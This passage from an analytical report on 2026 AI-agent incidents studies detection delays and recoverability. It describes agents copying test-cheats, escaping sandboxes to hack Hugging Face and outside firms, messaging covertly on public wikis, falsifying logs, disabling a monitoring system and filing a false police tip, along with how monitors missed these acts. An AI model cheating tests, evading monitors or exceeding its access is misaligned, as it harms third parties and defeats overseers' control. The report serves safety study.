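Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The "accepted" label may act as permission, and agents often cited it in their written reasoning. The cheat also gives agents a working method, which would explain why rejected cheats spread too. Permission alone had a large effect. When single agents saw no cheat but read that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such statement.

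Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating, but mostly when they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record hadn't marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% cheated if it had. In an experiment with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two.

The cheating also carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% against 32%), so starting a new conversation may be a simple way to limit the damage.

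Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. Each network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, which left 191 agents free to choose. On the first problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of these 191 agents that cheated rose from 11% (about 21 per network) to 30% (about 57) over three further rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, the final share was 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

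The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so at least 15 of the first 21 cheats must have had another cause. One possible cause is seeing honest work fail the test. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none when the record was empty. The problem also matters a great deal. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated.

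Not all models behave this way. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test.

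There is some evidence of spread outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to get false proofs accepted. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the false ones while looking for good techniques. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

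In another case, OpenAI's agents used a message board to share ways of cheating. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is unclear how strongly cheating spread there, because agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, removing the first offender would have prevented fewer of the later instances than Vaid's results suggest.

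### Passing a first case to other firms

Information about a first success can also help defenders, including those at other companies. In the summer of 2026, events at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to review past test runs, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found three incidents, all missed by live monitoring, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a misconfigured test environment, run by another company, that gave the models internet access.

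Anthropic received that warning without a reporting law. Several laws now require, or soon will require, developers to report serious incidents to a public authority.

| Law | Who has to report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most computationally expensive models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
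| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine | 15 days after becoming aware, 10 days for a death, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Original start date was August 2026, but largely without effect until the high-risk rules apply |

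EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious security breach, including theft of a model's weights.

These deadlines are short for an investigation but long for an attack that spreads quickly. Suppose a company discovers a new kind of harm and reports it to California on the fifteenth day. If the same method succeeds ten times a day against a second company's agents, it will have succeeded 150 times before the authority hears of the first case. A 72-hour deadline would reduce that to 30, provided the authority warned the second company at once.

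California's law doesn't require such a warning. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state's Office of Emergency Services only has to publish an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. Keeping the reports secret could make it harder for others to copy a new method before anyone has a fix. But another developer could wait a year for the summary and then find it too general to act on.

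The definitions also leave gaps. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer might therefore not have to report an agent that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody, even though other developers could learn from such a first case with little harm done.

Voluntary disclosure can fill some of these gaps, but the company then decides what to include. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress complained in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that the company hadn't fully answered questions about which models and what period its review covered, or whether it could now confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Another developer would need the same details to know where to search its own records.

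## How long have real AI harms run before anyone noticed?

After finding three incidents in July 2026, Anthropic found a fourth in August. One of its models had broken into outside systems in January, and nobody had noticed for about seven months.

The table lists five cases from 2026, including this one, in which AI agents did harm that nobody had asked for. Live monitoring is known to have raised the first alarm in only one of them. Outsiders or a *look-back review* (a search of stored records for harm that live monitoring missed) revealed the others.

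| Case | First harm | Alarm | Instances in between | What raised the alarm | What could be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over an internal server | June 26 | June 27 | Few before the alarm, but eight more days of activity after it | Live monitoring | Almost everything, since OpenAI rebuilt the server within hours of taking it offline |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 | By July 16 at Hugging Face, July 20 at OpenAI | About 700 agents took part and reached 41 servers | Outsider (the victim) | Stolen login details could be replaced, but copied data could not be recalled |
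| OpenAI agents trade messages on public wikis | Earlier in 2026 | Public on September 4 | Thousands of messages over several weeks | Outsiders, though OpenAI already knew | Most of it, since wiki edits are usually reversible |
| Anthropic models break into outside systems | January | July for three incidents, August for the earliest | Probably six more runs, in three incidents | Look-back review | Not the bulk copying of one company's user data |
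| An Anthropic model sends police a false tip | July 18 | September 28 | None known | Look-back review | Nearly everything, since nobody acted on the tip |

### Break-ins found in old logs

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside company and accidentally connected to the internet. Three of them involved newer models than the January incident did, so they presumably happened later. If so, noticing the January break-in and disconnecting the exercises from the internet would have prevented them.

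The later incidents involved more than unauthorised access. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, and used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An unreleased research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped once it identified them as real.

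The seven runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours each, so a fast response would have had time to work. An alarm after one hour and a response half an hour later would have prevented at least 85% of each run. In the case of the deleted database, by contrast, a single act did all the damage.

Anthropic's July search overlooked the set of runs that included the January one. Staff found that set only when they were gathering records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude read those. A human reviewer spending ten minutes on each would have needed more than 750 years of full-time work. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

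Seven runs in 481 million records is about one in 69 million. The rate was much higher when the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. The institute published its own report on August 4 and no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

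The base rate therefore depends heavily on what the agent is doing. An audit budget spread evenly over all 481 million records would have had almost no chance of finding the seven harmful runs. Even a small budget spent only on hacking tests with a live internet connection might have found something in the first few hours.

Anthropic also checked whether its current safeguards would have caught the three incidents it has studied closely. Its new live monitors caught such behaviour reliably, and the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three. But a new monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying, because the monitor accepted that the model was working in a simulation. Catching an incident that the developer already knows about is also weaker evidence that a monitor works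 than catching an unfamiliar one.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best-documented case began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. The test was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but agents got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to cheat. The timeline below comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, with times in UTC.

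| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet during training and wrote to an outside website | An internal team saw some of this activity at about the same time |
| June 26–27 | Took control of an internal server | Responders looked into an alert and advised that the test could continue |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders discovered the takeover, rebuilt the server, and let testing resume on July 7 |
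| July 8–13 | Reached the internet again and, from July 11, broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16 |
| July 19 | Spread further through OpenAI's own systems | An alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37 |
| July 20 | | OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face |

How long the harm ran depends on what counts as the first instance. The alert came on July 19, eight days after the break-in on July 11 and 54 days after agents first wrote to an outside website without permission, on May 26. The earliest trace is a stray file that an agent left on the internal server on April 20, five weeks before the first unauthorised write, but nobody could have recognised a harmful pattern from one file.

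OpenAI had several chances to stop the series before July 11. Staff saw part of it in May, and alerts led to investigations on June 27 and July 5. On June 27, responders traced the activity to the right test and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages. Of the four steps described earlier (detect, understand, decide, intervene), detection worked at least twice, and the failure came after that. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realize at the time how significant the messages were, and that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

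The repair on July 5 and 6 dealt with the takeover but did not end the series. Agents reached the internet again less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, so the response delay continued.

OpenAI's alert on July 19 came six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended, too late to limit the damage there. The alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, and responders connected it to the break-in only after they found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced some of those details. Hugging Face's records also pointed to OpenAI. If Hugging Face had not kept good records and been investigating the same events, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn what its agents had done.

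OpenAI itself was alerted while the harm was still under way, but responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the test. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and gained control of more of the company's computers. Much of the damage that day therefore falls under the term *rd* in the loss formula. One agent also completed its assigned hacking task three minutes before the shutdown began.

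Shutting down the models took even longer. OpenAI had stopped work involving the main research model's family by July 23, but found and shut down another version on July 29.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most did not take part in the attack.

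The agents exchanged an average of about 550 messages an hour over the five days or so, though many were harmless in themselves. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning event, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. At that rate, the agents would still have exchanged about 550 more messages between the first warning sign and the pause if the company had met both targets, and about 3,000 with the actual delay of July 19.

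OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. The company made this judgment with hindsight, and an alert would have helped only if the responders had treated it more seriously than the one on June 27.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and METR says these agents were often unreliable. The data also lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. In roughly 7% of the records METR evaluated, agents had falsified some entries, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its monitors see. If agents became better at falsifying records, however, a later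 review could miss the cases it was meant to find.

The damage was partly reversible. Responders disabled 311 of the stores that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Hugging Face could replace stolen login details. But agents had copied four private code collections and posted some private data where others could download it, and nobody could guarantee recovering every copy.

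### Message boards on public wikis

In late July CTech, an Israeli technology news site, relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI's review of this incident had found more cases of agents breaching their intended containment. One of Reuters' sources said the cases were limited in scope and that no agent was believed to have left OpenAI's own network.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, credits four independent researchers with discovering that agents in a web-research test had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis. OpenAI had already known for weeks about one such case, on a German wiki. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the company confirmed it only after Reuters published the story.

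Once researchers knew what to look for, they quickly found more cases. By September 9, five days after Willison's post, they had identified at least 12 more websites that the agents had reached (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* credits six groups with finding the sites, some of which were obscure wikis two decades old. It adds that the activity didn't amount to hacking, although the agents got around posting restrictions.

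Detecting a pattern after its first success is supposed to work this way, except that the first example came to light so late. The messages had been public all along, but few people visit an abandoned wiki, and a visitor who found one strange message would have had little reason to suspect it was part of a series. If OpenAI had published its own discovery immediately, the wikis' owners could have started searching weeks earlier.

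### A false tip to the police

A much smaller incident went unnoticed for longer than the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic had told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. One page had a police form for tips about an unsolved homicide, and the model used it to submit an invented sighting.

The Philadelphia police say the tip was dated July 18, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic found it in its own test logs 72 days later, on September 28, according to *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), an article on the small news site Novaknown. That date fits the police's complaint that the company took two months to tell them, reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

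Anthropic disclosed the incident on October 9, 11 days after finding it. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident, as California's does, could have shortened only that delay. Shortening the 72 days before discovery would have required better monitoring.

The police's automatic filter marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it. This prevented harm to the investigation, but it also removed the most likely way for an outsider to notice the problem. A detective who followed up the tip might have found within days that the witness didn't exist. A barrier that makes one instance harmless can therefore delay the discovery of its cause, and the same barrier may not stop the next instance.

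Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts this and other incidents into four categories, including running commands on outside servers and accessing data that the model should have paid for. Anthropic says the known cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins. Some involved federal, state and local government websites. Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) reports that Claude models also filed visa forms during tests and that the White House now requires disclosure.

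Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is sensible, because monitoring that finds a false police tip after ten weeks does little to protect the people who received it.

### Misuse by people

When people misuse an AI model, the developer can close their accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several had many victims before the company intervened.

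- A group with suspected links to the Russian state targeted more than 20 organisations. It took email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.
- Criminals connected with an extortion group called ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, from over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.
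- In another break-in, members of the same loose group went from first access to bulk theft within hours.

The second campaign averaged more than one victim organisation an hour, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. If that pace held, there would be about 28 more victims while a developer spent a day investigating an alarm before closing the account. Closing it could still protect other organisations, but couldn't recover data the criminals had already copied.

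Some of the criminals also stole access keys to AI models from the companies they broke into. They used one stolen key for about three weeks while attacking other organisations, including a French retail chain. As with a stolen payment card, the legitimate owner's ordinary history may make the account look trustworthy, and the owner may learn of the misuse only from a bill. Blocking the key stops its misuse, but the thieves can switch to another.

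An earlier analysis, Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), covers many more cases in less detail. It examines 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67%) had used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered.

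The high share at the preparation stage is mildly good news, because a developer that recognises preparation can close the account before anyone becomes a victim. That would be the first of the four outcomes, blocked beforehand. But some of the 560 may have carried out attacks by other means before or after the ban, and a ban doesn't delete malicious software they had already saved.

The analysis also shows that the number of techniques an attacker uses is weak evidence of how dangerous they are. The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. A state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 used 30, about as many as many medium-risk attackers, yet it received the highest possible risk score. It stood out because the model carried out most of the attack by itself, with people stepping in only at a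 few key moments.

The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. This may be because attackers became more dangerous, or because Anthropic got better at spotting or documenting elaborate attacks. The 832 accounts are only the banned accounts that Anthropic had enough detail to assess thoroughly, and an elaborate attack probably leaves more detail than a clumsy one.

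### Why the record gives no detection rate

We can't calculate a detection rate from the cases in this section. That rate is the number of harms found divided by the number that occurred, and we know only the number found. If five cases came to light, the true total could be six or 600.

The list also makes the delays look too short, because it leaves out harms that nobody has discovered yet. Suppose agents started doing harm a year ago at a steady rate, and each harm takes a year on average to come to light, with the same chance of discovery every month. By now people would have found only 37% of the harms, and the average delay among those would be about 3.4 months, less than a third of the true average. Most of the known incidents involving agents are from 2026, so this effect could be large.

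Long campaigns are more likely to be noticed, which creates a bias in the other direction. If a monitor has a 5% chance of noticing an active campaign each day, it will catch 5% of campaigns that last one day and 79% of those that last 30. If the two kinds were equally common, one-day campaigns would make up only 6% of those caught. A list of banned accounts could therefore suggest that misuse usually lasts for weeks, when much of it ends before anyone notices.

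The table probably makes live monitoring look less effective than it is. If a monitor blocks an agent's action before it takes effect, there is no first harm to record, so the table leaves the case out. Its single entry for live monitoring is therefore weak evidence of how often monitors succeed.

Severity also affects which harms become public. Hugging Face had a strong reason to investigate because somebody had broken into its servers, but nobody outside Anthropic had any reason to look for a police tip in a spam folder. Harms with an obvious victim tend to reach the public record, while minor or quiet ones tend to reach it only if the company searches its logs and publishes the results. Anthropic's two rows may reflect its searches as much as its models' conduct, so the table doesn't show which developer has the safest agents.

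Two separate searches can sometimes give a rough estimate of what both have missed. Ecologists use the method to count animals that they can't all catch:

estimated total = (found by first search × found by second search) / found by both

Anthropic's first search found three break-ins, and the second found the same three and one more. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean that the two searches together missed none. This estimate is unreliable because four incidents are far too few and the searches weren't independent, as the method assumes. Both relied on AI to read the records, so both could have missed a kind of harm that the AI didn't recognise. Anthropic also knew about all four incidents before it began the second search.

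The police tip, in which a model impersonated a murder witness, shows another limit. It came to light 19 days after Anthropic published the results of the wider search. Those results didn't rule it out, since Anthropic had claimed only to have found no other cases "of similar or worse severity". The search may also not have covered that test.

Finding no incidents is more reassuring when the search would have caught most of them. If a search would catch 90% of serious incidents, finding nothing cuts the odds that one has occurred by 90%, compared with only 30% for a search that would catch 30%.

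METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report suggests the second figure shouldn't be dismissed. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it. METR gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

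METR's view matters because models' limited ability is only a temporary protection. If models become more capable and monitoring doesn't improve, the absence of known catastrophes will be no more informative than it is now, but monitoring could miss greater harms.

Better records would help investigators count harms that nobody noticed at the time. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep logs of what agents did, system documentation and information about the tools agents used, and make these available to investigators on request. According to The Decoder, after the Hugging Face incident METR also asked for outside investigators to be able to run automated searches over training data, partly to learn how often similar incidents had occurred before anyone was looking for them.

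## Which AI risks can be recovered from after a first failure?

After each of the agent incidents of 2026, the companies could still investigate, repair their systems and retrain their models. In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described this kind of situation as a *low-stakes setting*. In such a setting, a few decisions by an AI matter little compared with its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

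Suppose an AI sorts a shop's customer complaints, and a new product brings complaints unlike any it has seen. For a week, it sorts many of them incorrectly. Staff correct the errors, the developer retrains the AI on the corrections, and the errors become rare. Nobody has to foresee the new complaints, because the mistakes do little harm and can be used as training data.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, give a formal version. With a perfect training signal, an AI that keeps retraining should fall short of an aligned one by a total of no more than roughly:

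ρ × latency × √T

Here ρ (rho) is the most that any one decision can cost, the latency is the number of decisions the AI makes before it can learn from a given one, and *T* is the total number of decisions. If ρ is $10 and the latency is 50 decisions, the limit is about $50,000 after 10,000 decisions, or $5 per decision. After a million decisions it is about $500,000, or 50 cents per decision. The total limit keeps growing, but the limit per decision shrinks. If one decision could cost $10 million, however, the limit after a million decisions would still be about $500,000 per decision, which is too high to be reassuring.

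This kind of limit has been proved only for simpler (convex) learning problems. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but doesn't prove it. He also split the alignment problem into a low-stakes part and a part about handling catastrophes, which implies that the low-stakes assumption will sometimes fail. That assumption requires, for example, that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

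### A safety argument that depends on low stakes

Buhl and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, build on this setting in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. The system is an agent that does research inside an AI company. It works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The safety case addresses the risk that the agent might sabotage the research, for instance by faking results.

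The developers train the agent through *debate*, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge rewards the winner. The safety case needs four claims to hold:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays well gives correct answers, apart from a small share of errors.
3. This share won't grow much during use, because training continues.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

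A low error rate and continued training are not enough when a single act can cause unacceptable harm. Even a rare error could cause that harm, and continued training corrects an error only after the system has made it. The developer would need other evidence that the system's good behavior in training will continue in use.

The chance of sabotage depends heavily on how many bad actions it requires. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per run and gets one in 1,000 wrong on average. If errors are independent, the chance of sabotage in a given run is 63% when one bad action is enough, but about one in nine million when it takes ten in the same run. If the agent instead made ten errors together in every tenth run, its error rate would be the same, but its chance of sabotage in a given run would be 10%.

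Buhl and colleagues write that the low-stakes claim "probably will not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems". They still think the argument is useful, because early systems under careful conditions might do research that makes later ones safer, but they don't consider it strong with the techniques available in 2025.

### Five tests

Whether people can recover from a first failure depends on five questions.

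1. **Is the harm of one instance bounded?**
2. **Can someone reverse it or compensate for it?**
3. **Can someone stop it faster than it repeats?**
4. **Do the means of detection and correction survive it?**
5. **Do instances come one at a time, or at once from many copies of a model?**

Developers and regulators use similar criteria. OpenAI prioritises preparing for risks that are, among other things, severe and "instantaneous or irremediable". The criteria in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises them, include whether a risk could outpace efforts to contain it and whether the damage would be hard to reverse. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates agent failures partly on how far the harm could reach and whether anyone could detect the failure before harm occurs, though these ratings are based on judgment rather than measurement.

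A harm is bounded if someone can name a ceiling in advance, such as a spending limit, but the ceiling can still be too high. The catastrophic risks in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A large country could absorb the financial loss, but the deaths would be irreversible.

**Reversal and compensation.** Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes.

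| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading a database record | Act alone |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Creating a database table that someone can remove | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
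| Hard to recover | Human help, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing who has access to an account | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Not possible | Sending private data to an outsider | Never act alone |

Exact restoration is possible only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever wants to restore it has the authority to do so alone, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first condition, but it doesn't ensure the other two.

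Reversibility is hard to judge even for people who study it. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 software tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change anything, they classed 115 as irreversible. Sufi later rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Only 75 of these ratings matched the original labels, and 67 of the other 73 tools were rated less reversible than before.

To prevent even the next instance of a failure, people have to respond in less time than the gap between instances. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a director of alignment at Meta who watched an agent start deleting her emails in bulk. Stop commands from her phone didn't work, and by the time she reached her computer and ended the program, the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. She noticed the problem immediately, so nearly all the avoidable damage came from the delay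 in stopping the agent.

Retraining helps only while people can still see what went wrong and change the system. In October 2026, OpenAI said its agents had disabled parts of an internal monitoring system (Rao, *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*, 2026). The company found out, so some other means of detection must still have worked.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies of a model, and each fails on average once in 10,000 days. If the failures are independent, about one copy fails each day, and the developer can learn from the first few. If all the copies share a fault that the same rare event triggers, all 10,000 fail together about once in 27 years. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but in the second the developer has no smaller failure to learn from first.

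A risk doesn't have to pass every test to be recoverable. A wrongly deleted shopping list may be impossible to restore, but the loss is small. However, if people can no longer detect or correct failures, passing the other tests helps little, because they couldn't respond to the next failure.

The table gives a rough judgment for nine risks.

| Risk | Bounded? | Reversible or compensable? | Stoppable in time? | Does oversight survive? | One at a time? | Recoverable? |
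|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty advice | Usually, but some advice can kill | Usually | Yes, once someone notices | Yes | No, many users can get the same answer | Usually, though sources disagree |
| Scams | Yes, by what the victim can pay or borrow | Partly, through refunds | Sometimes | Yes | Not if software runs them | For society, but not for every victim |
| Deleted data | By what the agent can reach | With a separate copy | Not if one act deletes everything | Yes, unless logs and backups go too | Usually | Depends on the backup |
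| Leaked data | By what the records contain | Passwords yes, private facts no | Not once others have copies | Yes | Usually | Depends on content and scale |
| Cyber intrusion | Depends on the target | Computers mostly, injuries no | Sometimes | Not always | Not necessarily | Depends on scale |
| Stolen model weights | No | No | Only during the transfer | It doesn't reach the stolen copy | No, the thief can run many copies | Theft is permanent, later harm uncertain |
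| Published dangerous knowledge | No | Only by replacing what it threatens | No | Usually | No, any reader can use it | Depends on whether a replacement exists |
| Biological misuse | Not if the agent is contagious | Deaths no | Most easily before release | Under strain | An outbreak spreads by itself | Depends on scale |
| Takeover by AI | No | No | No, once it succeeds | No | Possibly many AIs at once | No |

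### Faulty advice, scams and deleted data

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian treat a chatbot's mistakes as recoverable, but 42 of the 695 cases in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* had no effective repair, because a correction failed, didn't exist or was no longer possible. In one, ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and OpenAI refused to correct or delete the answer. A user can discard such an answer, but the person it describes may never learn that it exists.

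An AI failure can be recoverable for some people and not for others. Someone who gets faulty advice can easily recover if they can check it and have time to change course, but a patient who takes a fatal dose cannot. A shared model can also recommend the same wrong dose to thousands of people before anyone reports it, although a developer who learns of the error can usually correct it for all users at once.

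Money can partly make up for the harm scams cause. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) considers most financial harm recoverable through compensation, jobs or aid, but notes that exclusion from the financial system can prolong it. The British figures given earlier only partly fit this, since victims of investment scams recovered less than half of their losses. A retired person who loses most of a pension may not have time to earn it back. Banks and police can still investigate afterwards, and people can use what they learn from one victim's report to protect others.

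Whether deleted data can be recovered depends almost entirely on preparation. Microsoft's AI Red Team, whose work Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite, lists a failure in which someone asks an agent to delete one record and it deletes the whole table. This is an inconvenience if there is a recent backup, provided the agent couldn't delete that too.

Restoring a backup can erase work done after the backup was made. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, changed the file again to represent a colleague's later work, and then restored the version from before the agent's edit. This erased the later work every time. A procedure that merged the changes kept the colleague's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

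It may also be hard to tell from an action's name whether someone can undo it. In the same study, reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. An agent that always treats closing tabs as harmless would therefore sometimes destroy a user's unsaved writing.

### Leaked data and cyber intrusion

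A backup can't undo the disclosure of information. Recovery depends on whether someone can make the disclosed information useless, which is easy to do with a leaked password by changing it. Nobody can do this for a leaked medical diagnosis, though money may compensate the patient.

Recovery also depends on the scale of the harm. If an agent leaks one employee's home address, the employer can pay for better locks or a move. That remedy would be unaffordable for everyone in the more than 300,000 national identity records taken in the espionage campaign described earlier, and a government can't easily give that many people new identities.

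<br>

Intruders cause both reversible and irreversible harm, so recovery depends mainly on what they reach. OpenAI could rebuild a server within hours, and Hugging Face could replace stolen login details. A hospital can also rebuild its computers, but patients can die during the outage, and that harm can't be reversed.

Cyberattacks that are recoverable one at a time may not be recoverable when many happen at once. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an August 2026 open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter names hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. If one hospital loses its systems, ambulances can take patients to the next one. If every hospital in a region loses them on the same day, ambulances have nowhere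 in the region to take patients, and the engineers who could restore one hospital in a week have twenty to restore.

### Stolen weights and published knowledge

The theft of a model's weights is permanent, but it is less clear how long the theft matters. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared the theft of AI technology to industrial espionage, in which thieves usually lag a fair distance behind. If anyone could download an equally capable model six months later, the thief's advantage would last about six months.

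The release of better models reduces the competitive harm from a stolen model more than it reduces the safety risk. A stolen model that can help with a cyberattack can still do so after better models exist, unless defenders have improved in the meantime.

Knowledge is even harder to contain, because a reader needs no special computers to keep it. For example, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are keeping their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries secret.

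Those methods could not be withdrawn once published. Secrecy therefore gains time, but nobody knows how much. Two companies made such discoveries separately, and they warn in their statement that American labs aren't the only ones doing research.

The lasting remedy is to replace whatever the knowledge threatens. The weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers and use different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. If the rest of the internet switches before anyone else can exploit the weaknesses, the discovery will have done little harm. But the companies haven't said whether the weaknesses could expose encrypted messages. If so, switching wouldn't protect messages that somebody had already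 recorded.

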